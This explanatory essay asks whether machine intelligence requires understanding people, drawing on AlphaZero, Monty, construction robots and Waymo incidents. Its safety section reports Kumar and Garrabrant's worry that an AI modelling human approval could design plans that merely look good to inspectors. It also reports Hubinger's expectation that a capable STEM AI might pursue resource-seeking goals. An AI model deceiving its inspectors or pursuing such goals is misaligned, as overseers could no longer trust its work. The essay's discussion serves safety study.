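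DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaZero the rules of the game and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network estimates how promising each legal move is and which side will probably win. At first these estimates are worthless. Before each move, AlphaZero uses them to explore some of the ways the game could continue, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. AlphaZero then adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search chose and its forecasts come closer to the games' results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the improvement continues over millions of games.

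AlphaZero didn't need to account for people's feelings because, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best moves are good against anybody. In a negotiation, however, both sides can gain, and the best offer depends on what the other person wants.

Chess also suits self-play unusually well. Its rules are simple and exact, so a program can work out the position that any move would produce. It can lose a million games without doing any damage, and every game ends in a clear result. A robot building a habitat on Mars would have no exact rules for how dust behaves and only a few drills to learn with, and somebody would have to decide what counted as a well-built habitat. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a machine can master a hard intellectual task without learning about people, but only weak evidence that it could master most tasks that way.

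### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning team, thinks the method can go much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, acknowledge that language models became very general by training on human data, but predict that a new generation of agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". They expect the data that agents produce by acting to far exceed everything people have written, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. The agents would rely on world models and keep learning for months or years.

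Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, where he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe, at a valuation of about $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that in June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. By September it had hired six people whom it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. The company confirmed the hires to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, but declined to say more. The funding and hires show that investors and experienced researchers take the plan seriously,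 but they aren't evidence that it works.

Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant correction. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* calls this the "big world hypothesis". If it is right, a machine trained in a simulator without people would have to keep learning wherever it worked.

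A machine that learns from experience can also learn about people. An agent that ran a shop for a year would learn which customers haggle and which take offence. It might end up understanding people better than a language model does, without having read anything about them. Silver and Sutton's plan concerns where a machine's knowledge comes from, but Hawkins's claim is about the content of that knowledge. Their success would therefore support Hawkins only if the machine became generally intelligent before it had much to do with people.

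### Monty

Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's system, is an attempt to build a machine based on Hawkins's theory of the neocortex. Hawkins and four colleagues published the first measurements of its abilities in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025).

Monty's central component is the learning module, a program that does the job of a cortical column. It learns an object piece by piece, as a column learns a coffee cup through one fingertip. A simulated camera views a small patch of the object's surface, and the module receives the surface's position, orientation, curvature and colour at the centre of the patch. As the camera moves, the module calculates how far the sensed point has shifted and stores each new reading at the matching place in the object's reference frame.

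To recognise an object, Monty begins with thousands of guesses about what the object is, its orientation and where on it the camera is pointing. A patch of curved red surface might belong to a mug or a bowl. Each guess implies something about what the camera will find after its next movement, and Monty raises or lowers the guess's score depending on how well it matches what the camera finds. A mismatch in shape lowers the score, but a mismatch in colour doesn't, because a mug can be any colour. Monty stops when one guess is well ahead of the others, or after 500 steps if none is.

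Monty can also choose where to look. If its two best guesses are a mug and a soup can, it lines up its models of both, finds the point where they differ most, and moves the camera to where the handle should be. In one test this raised its accuracy only from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent, because following edges and curves already worked well. Several learning modules can also vote, as Hawkins thinks columns do. Voting reduces the number of movements needed and keeps accuracy about the same.

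The researchers tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects, such as cups, boxes and cutlery. In training, they showed it each object from 14 angles and gave it the object's name and orientation. The table shows how often it then identified the object correctly. When it did, the researchers also measured the error in its estimate of the object's orientation.

| Test | Correct (%) | Typical error in angle (degrees) |
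|---|---|---|
| Angles from training | 98.6 | 0 |
| Angles from training, with errors added to the readings | 95.1 | 3 |
| New angles | 93.0 | 4.5 |
| New angles, with errors added | 88.1 | 6 |
| New angles, with errors added and every object bright blue | 73.1 | 7 |

The last result is impressive because without colour many of the objects would be hard for a person to tell apart. Monty also learned quickly. After only eight views of each object, about 600 in all, it correctly named 88 per cent of the objects at new angles, although its estimates of the angle were still off by 46 degrees on average.

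Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that take in a whole image at once. The main one had already been trained on 14 million pictures, and another had no prior training. They then trained both on images of the 77 objects from the same 14 angles. They report that Monty compares favourably in how quickly it learns, how well it retains what it has learned and how little computing it needs. Deep networks tend to overwrite what they know when they learn something new, whereas Monty can add a model of a spoon without altering its model of a mug.

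Leadholm and colleagues carefully tuned the main network they compared with Monty, so it wasn't a weak baseline. But they didn't train it on altered copies of the images, a standard way to get more from a small dataset, because they wanted both systems to learn from the same data. The task also suits Monty, which is designed to store shapes in three dimensions. The results are therefore better evidence for Monty's way of learning objects than for its chances of overtaking deep learning in general.

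Monty's training contained almost nothing about people, though people had made and labelled the objects. A mug has a handle so that people can hold it without burning their hands. Monty learns where the handle is and uses it to tell a mug from a can, but its model doesn't connect the handle with hands.

Monty's abilities are still very narrow. In these tests it saw one object at a time, with nothing else in view, and only had to name it and judge its angle. *The Thousand Brains Project* calls it a simple, first-generation system. In the first quarter of 2026 its developers were still working on sensing and moving. They improved how it models objects made of several parts and built a prototype connection to MuJoCo, a physics simulator (Thousand Brains Project, *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review*, 2026).

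The developers don't think Monty will remain ignorant of people. On the project's forum, a humanities scholar (markellingsen, in *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*) worried that such a system would lack any sense of ethics. Viviane Clay replied that Monty can't learn abstract concepts yet, but that once it can, it should also be able to learn models of religions and ethics. People would decide how to use those models. She compared the question to asking whether a map has ethics. Her prediction follows from Hawkins's theory that one circuit can learn any subject, but the developers can't yet test it with Monty, which is currently able to tell a fork from a spoon. If Monty ever designs bridges before it knows anything about people, Hawkins will have an example of a capable machine that doesn't understand them.

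### Keeping a machine ignorant on purpose

Some AI safety researchers want machines that don't understand people, because such machines would be worse at deceiving us. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of engineers inspecting an AI's plans for a new city's transport system. If the AI knows nothing about people's judgement, plans that look good probably are good. If it has learned what people approve of, the plans may look good only because it designed them to please the inspectors.

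They also worry about programming mistakes. If a programmer accidentally reverses the goal of a machine meant to solve puzzles, it will avoid solving them, which does little harm. The same mistake in a machine meant to give people what they want might lead it to give them what they most dread, because it could use its model of people to work out what that is. A third worry is that a very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

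Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that these arguments are decisive. They recommend more research on capable systems that don't model people, and suggest that a machine trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to learn about us than one trained on our text and videos. But they admit that it isn't obvious how to use such a machine well. For example, a transport system is for passengers, so even describing the task gives the machine some information about them.

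*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a plan called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train the AI only on abstract problems in these subjects, and would use transparency tools, which inspect what a model is computing, to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Hubinger thinks such an AI might help to cure major diseases or develop nanotechnology, and that these benefits could outweigh those of any other advanced AI.

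The plan has serious drawbacks. STEM AI couldn't do most of the jobs people want done. It also couldn't help make other AI systems safe, which involves thinking about what people want. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the means of controlling it. It could also harm people without understanding them, as a bulldozer driver can wreck a bird's nest without knowing anything about birds. Hubinger expects that the most capable versions might pursue goals that conflict with ours, such as acquiring resources.

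Mathematics problems, like engineering manuals, have human authors, so training only on them wouldn't keep information about people out of the data. In a school algebra exam, the answer is usually a whole number or a simple fraction because the examiner wanted the working to come out neatly. A model that learned to treat messy answers as probably wrong would have learned something about examiners, even if nobody had told it that examiners exist. Kumar and Garrabrant argue more generally that even abstract puzzles carry information about their designers. Developers could avoid some of this by generating problems at random, but most random problems are either trivial or too hard to solve, and choosing the interesting ones requires human judgement.

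These proposals also face a difficulty whichever side is right about intelligence. If a machine can't become a general learner without understanding people, STEM AI will remain a specialised tool. If it can, a successful STEM AI will be good at learning new subjects, including people. It might not need much evidence to learn about them. An engineer who had never met a human could infer from a staircase roughly how long human legs are, and from a lock that people sometimes take each other's things. STEM AI's developers would have to keep preventing it from learning something it was well able to learn. The safety benefit would last only as long as they succeeded, which is presumably why Hubinger's plan relies on inspection as well as the choice of training data.

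### Where to put the soil

Even a machine built only for engineering needs orders from people. Stuart Russell argues that people can't state their goals completely, so a machine that treats an order as a complete goal will sometimes do terrible things in carrying it out. He proposes that machines should aim at what people want, begin unsure of what that is, and treat what people say and do as evidence about it. On this view, a machine needs some social understanding to take orders well.

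Hawkins's defenders can reply that a blueprint can specify a goal without any theory of the client. The architect has to understand people to find out what the client wants and turn it into lengths, angles and materials. But whoever builds from the drawing, whether a person or a machine, needs to understand only the drawing.

Both arguments are less convincing when the drawing leaves something out. Suppose a woman wants a drain across her garden, and a robot receives a drawing of a trench 20 metres long, half a metre wide and a metre deep. Digging it will produce 10 cubic metres of soil, which builders call spoil, and nobody has told the robot where to put it.

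Knowing about soil can help the robot decide where to put the spoil. The quickest place is right beside the trench, but a heavy heap there can push the side in, and a collapsed trench no longer matches the drawing. A robot that knew some physics would move the heap back. But if there is a flower bed two metres away and a patch of gravel ten metres away, a robot that considered only physics would choose the flower bed because it is closer. It could bury the roses and still dig a trench that matches the drawing exactly.

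The company could save the roses by adding a box to the form for the location of the spoil and programming the robot to stop and ask if the box is empty. The robot still wouldn't need to know why anyone likes roses. The social understanding would belong to the form's designer, who knew that clients complain about soil. But a form covers only what its designer thought of. For example, the trench might cross a small mound with two crossed sticks on it, where the children have buried a hamster, and no company has a box for that on its form.

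Another remedy is to tell the robot to change as little as possible apart from the trench. Kumar and Garrabrant mention research on measuring such side effects, which doesn't depend on modelling people. The robot could pile the soil on a sheet and put it back once the drain was in. But a drain 20 centimetres across takes up about 0.6 cubic metres, so some soil would be left over. The robot could spread it thinly over the lawn or heap it in a corner, and which of these is the smaller change depends largely on what the owner cares about.

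Russell's robot would treat the missing instruction as a reason to find out more. Suppose asking the client takes two minutes and moving the heap later would take an hour. If the robot estimates a 10 per cent chance that she would object to the gravel, guessing would add an average of six minutes, so it should ask. If the chance is only 2 per cent, guessing would add an average of 1.2 minutes, so it should go ahead. A robot whose only goal is to match the drawing would never gain by asking, because no answer could make the trench match any better.

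To make this calculation, Russell's robot needs to estimate how likely people are to object and how much they would mind. A record of past complaints might be enough for common cases. But there would probably be no record for the mound with the crossed sticks, and the robot would have to recognise that somebody might care about it before it could decide to ask. The blueprint reply fails here because if neither the client nor the architect notices that the drawing has left out something that matters, the machine has to.

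This is a strong argument that a machine working for people should understand them, but a much weaker one that general intelligence requires it. A robot that buried one client's roses, like the robot on its first day driving in Manhattan, would show a lack of general intelligence only if it failed to learn from the mistake. But once it had learned to ask the next client about flower beds, it would know something about people, which is a problem for anyone who wanted to keep it ignorant of them for safety.

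The Martian robots would have less trouble with the soil. They could work out from physics that they had to keep it off the solar panels and out of their own way. Physics would give them no reason to keep it away from the habitat's windows, because a heap outside one would spoil the view for years without damaging the building. They could ask Earth where to put the soil, but they would need to suspect that somebody would want to look out before they thought to ask about the windows.

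## Machines at work on building sites and roads

A few machines on Earth already do parts of the work that Hawkins imagined robots doing on Mars. One is HEAP, a 12-tonne excavator that researchers at ETH Zurich adapted to build walls out of loose boulders without mortar. Their paper *A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials* (2023) describes two of HEAP's walls. The first is freestanding, 10 metres long and 4 metres high. The second is a retaining wall in a Swiss park, 65.5 metres long and 6 metres high, beside 665 square metres of terraces that the excavator also shaped.

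According to Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues, who described an earlier version of HEAP, a designer indicates the surface that the finished wall should have, and software works out which stone goes where. According to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous Excavator Builds Retaining Wall*, the excavator picks up each stone, scans it with cameras and lidar, which measures distances by laser, and puts it down again. Once it has scanned a small stock of stones, the software makes an initial plan for the wall. The excavator scans each stone again after placing it, and the software updates the plan.

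The first wall contains 109 boulders and pieces of concrete weighing about a tonne on average. *HEAP* (2021) reports an average placement error of about 13 centimetres. Each stone took 17.4 minutes, which Vision Systems Design calls nearly as fast as human operators could manage. *Grasping and Object Reorientation for Autonomous Construction of Stone Structures* reports that the excavator's first grip succeeded 82 per cent of the time, and that the machine could plan a new grip by itself when a stone slipped.

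HEAP built that wall indoors, on a concrete slab, with nobody in the cab. In the park, where the wall took 938 pieces, a person drove the excavator and dealt with surprises, such as a stone that fell or didn't settle as expected. HEAP therefore needed more help in the park, but the help was with driving and handling stones, not with understanding people.

Terenzi and Hutter (2023) describe another excavation system from ETH Zurich, which digs pits, in *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning*. The user selects the shape of the hole on a map of the site, and the software decides where the excavator should stand, in what order to dig and how to move the soil. Each digging cycle took about 30 seconds, which is comparable to a human operator's time. Terenzi and Hutter write that a plan for disposing of the soil depends on the final shape of the ground and the machinery available. Presumably somebody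 would have to mark a flower bed on the map to keep the soil off it.

NASA has tested robots for building in space, including on other planets before people arrive. In a laboratory, three of them assembled a shed-sized shelter in a little over 100 hours. Nanowerk's *Self-assembling robotic structures with mechanical metamaterials for autonomous construction* reports that they used 256 blocks, or about one every 24 minutes. Engineers supplied the plan, and software divided it into tasks and simulated them beforehand. One robot fetched the blocks, a second put them in place, and a third climbed through the inside of the structure, bolting them together.

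NASA's robots keep track of where they are without machine vision. They can do this by lining up each step with the structure, because every block has the same shape. The system corrects its own errors, though staff watched it throughout. Christine Gregg, the project's chief engineer, says it is very hard to build robots that cope with a typical construction site. Her team instead made simple ones for "an extremely structured lattice environment".

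Commercial machines also work best where the job is regular. Some drive the steel piles that hold up solar panels, using satellite positioning to find each point on an engineer's plan. Solar farms suit them because the machine repeats the same task across a large field, and people have few reasons to walk through the area where it is working.

### Keeping people out of the way

Building sites can often keep people away from a machine so that it doesn't need to predict what they will do. The simplest method is an exclusion zone, an area that nobody may enter while the machine is running. As a backup, sensors can stop the machine if anyone comes too close, and a supervisor, nearby or watching by video, decides when it can start again. The machine has to detect people, but it doesn't have to know what they want. Railways similarly put barriers across roads, so a train doesn't need to predict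 whether a cyclist will hurry across the track.

Whoever plans the site still has to understand people. For example, a manager should expect scaffolders to climb over a fence that separates them from the only toilet. She uses that understanding once, when she decides where to put the fence, and the machine can then work all day without it.

This arrangement causes delays when several trades share a space. Suppose an excavator needs 15 metres clear on every side. That closes about 700 square metres, nearly half of a 30-by-50-metre site, and the plumbers and electricians have to wait or work elsewhere. The manager could instead let people through and rely on sensors to stop the machine. But if people cross its path 40 times a day and each stop lasts 90 seconds, the excavator loses an hour of work a day. A human operator would lose less time, because he can catch a plumber's eye, see that she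 is waiting for him to finish, and keep digging.

A machine that understood people could therefore save money on a crowded site, though scheduling the plumbers for another day might save more. Robots working on Mars before the crew arrived would have no people to keep away. But they would also have no supervisor nearby, and radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel each way, so they would have to deal with hazards such as falling boulders themselves.

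HEAP and NASA's robots show that machines can do useful construction work without understanding people. They are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because none of them has it. Arranging the work to suit a machine reduces how much it needs to understand about the physical world, as well as about people. NASA's robots do well on a regular lattice, but they couldn't build a wall from boulders, let alone find out why a drill keeps jamming. Their success therefore doesn't show that a machine could be intelligent enough to work without such arrangements and still know nothing about people.

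### Cars among pedestrians

A driverless car shares the street with people who may be late for work, looking at their phones or chasing a ball. It can't be fenced off from them, so it has to predict what they will do.

Self-driving cars usually predict people's movements with a neural network trained on recordings of traffic. In training, developers compare the network's forecasts with what people in the recordings did, and adjust it to reduce its errors. On the road, the car's sensors track the position and speed of everyone nearby. The network takes the last few moments of each person's movement, together with a map of the road, and produces several paths the person might follow over the next few seconds, each with a probability. For a woman standing at the kerb, it might give a 75 per cent chance that she stays there and a 25 per cent chance that she crosses. Another program then chooses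 a speed and a route that are safe for the likely paths.

Nobody has to tell the network what the woman wants. In this, it is like the robot beside the trench that had learned only how often people step forward after a glance. But a driving network learns from far more examples, and it might develop something that works like a record of people's intentions. Watching the car stop at a crossing wouldn't show whether the network had done so.

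Alphabet's Waymo runs thousands of driverless taxis in American cities. In December 2025 it said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A fair test of the company's figure would have to compare people and Waymo's cars on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather. Even a large advantage might not come from understanding pedestrians, because a car that looks in every direction at once, brakes quickly and never drives drunk could hit far fewer people than we do while understanding them much less well. Fridman worried partly that such a car would get nowhere among pedestrians who knew it would stop, but that would cause delays rather than deaths.

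A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 illustrates the difference between reacting to people and anticipating them. A child on her way to school ran out from behind a vehicle, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If the model is right, the difference is substantial, because a car moving at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one moving at 6.

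The comparison seems to concern what happens after the child appears, but a careful driver might have slowed down before then. According to *Investigation PE26001* (2026), the document that opened the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's inquiry, the crash happened within two blocks of the school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Anyone who knows how parents and children behave when they are late might expect a child to run out from between the cars. A machine could get the same benefit from a rule to drive at 10 miles per hour near schools at that time of day, but somebody who understood children would have to write the rule, or the car would have to learn it from many mornings outside schools.

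### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses but then drove on too early. In Austin, Texas, one did this while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

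Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting the "intended behavior" of other road users. Under this software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to let it through. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

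The mistake therefore came from wrongly predicting what another driver was trying to do. Someone who knew that a school bus stops to let children on and off would not think its driver wanted the road cleared. But a car can obey this law without judging the driver's intentions. A much simpler machine that always stayed still while the red lights were flashing would also have avoided the mistake. Waymo's fix was closer to that approach. It changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus.

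Another incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus illegally.

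The remote assistant and the other drivers understood people as well as anyone does, but the car needed a correct answer about some lights. Companies use remote assistants for cases where their cars are uncertain, which makes it harder to tell how much the cars can do alone. After an investigation, Markey (2026), a US senator, complained to NHTSA that the industry was "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators".

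Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than people do. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company said human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year, while its own cars had received at least two dozen. But Austin has far more human drivers than driverless taxis, so these totals don't show which kind of driver is more likely to pass a school bus improperly.

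### Emergency scenes and broken traffic lights

Driverless cars have also caused trouble for the police, firefighters and ambulance crews. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Three years later, the regulator NHTSA described "a clear pattern" in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In its letter to developers, NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and refused to treat emergency scenes as rare exceptions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the letter named no company and set no standard for improvement.

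Several of these failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding people. A car that drives through a line of cones has either failed to recognise them or failed to treat them as a barrier. It could learn to stay behind cones without knowing why people put them there.

The cause is harder to identify when a self-driving car blocks an ambulance. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a Waymo car that inched forward in the road while an ambulance was trying to get through after a shooting in Austin. An officer eventually got in and drove it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way, and the head of the local ambulance service did not think the delay had affected any patient. If Waymo's account is right, the car had detected that it needed to move but was slow to find a way out, which could also happen to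 a driver who knew what the ambulance crew wanted.

Police officers directing traffic provide better evidence. The Police Executive Research Forum asked officials in four cities about driverless cars and reports that the cars "do not always respond appropriately" to officers directing traffic. A raised palm is a standard signal, and a network could learn to recognise it from enough examples. But an officer sometimes has to improvise. If her torch failed, she might stand in the lane and wave her jacket. Most drivers would stop, even if they had never seen anyone direct traffic with a jacket, because they could see what she was trying to do.

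Researchers could use this to test whether a car understands officers or only recognises their signals, by keeping the officer's purpose the same and changing how she expresses it. A car that obeyed standard gestures but ignored the jacket would probably have learned only the gestures. A car that stopped for the jacket might be stopping for anything in the road, so the researchers would also need an officer who used the jacket to wave the car on.

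Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a similar case. Police in California sometimes slow motorway traffic by weaving across the lanes in front of it, and here they did so because there were workers on the road ahead. A video appears to show a Waymo car trying to overtake the police cars on the left until they moved to block it. A driver who saw only the movement might look for a gap, as they would behind a drunk driver. To respond correctly, a driver who doesn't know the manoeuvre has to realise that the police want everyone to stay behind them. Of all the incidents here, this one looks most like a lack of social understanding. But a driver who had learned what the manoeuvre means wouldn't need to work out what the police want, and Waymo could program its cars never to overtake weaving police cars.

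The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 is also open to both explanations. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that the power cut stranded more than a thousand Waymo cars. Most moved again after a few minutes, but people had to remove 60. When traffic lights fail, drivers have to take turns, and often work out whose turn it is by watching who edges forward. A car that couldn't interpret this might wait indefinitely. However, Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, say only that the lack of traffic lights confused the cars. A car that relied too heavily on seeing a working light could freeze even at an empty junction.

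### Who learns from the mistakes

As with the Mars robot on its first day in Manhattan, what matters for general intelligence is whether the cars learn from their mistakes.

With the school buses, people did most of the learning. Waymo's engineers noticed in October 2025 that the cars were passing buses more often, found the cause and wrote a software update, which they installed on every affected car by 17 November. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. It has not yet decided whether the remedy was inadequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so the cars may have improved since then.

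Human drivers also break this law repeatedly, but a new driver who got a ticket for passing a school bus could understand what she had done wrong and apply the lesson to the next bus. Waymo's cars needed engineers to find the fault. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires social understanding might say that the cars learn poorly because they don't understand people.

The cars have similar trouble when no people are involved. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) because on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. If engineers have to correct how the cars handle water as well as school buses, the cars' difficulty with learning is probably more general than a lack of social understanding.
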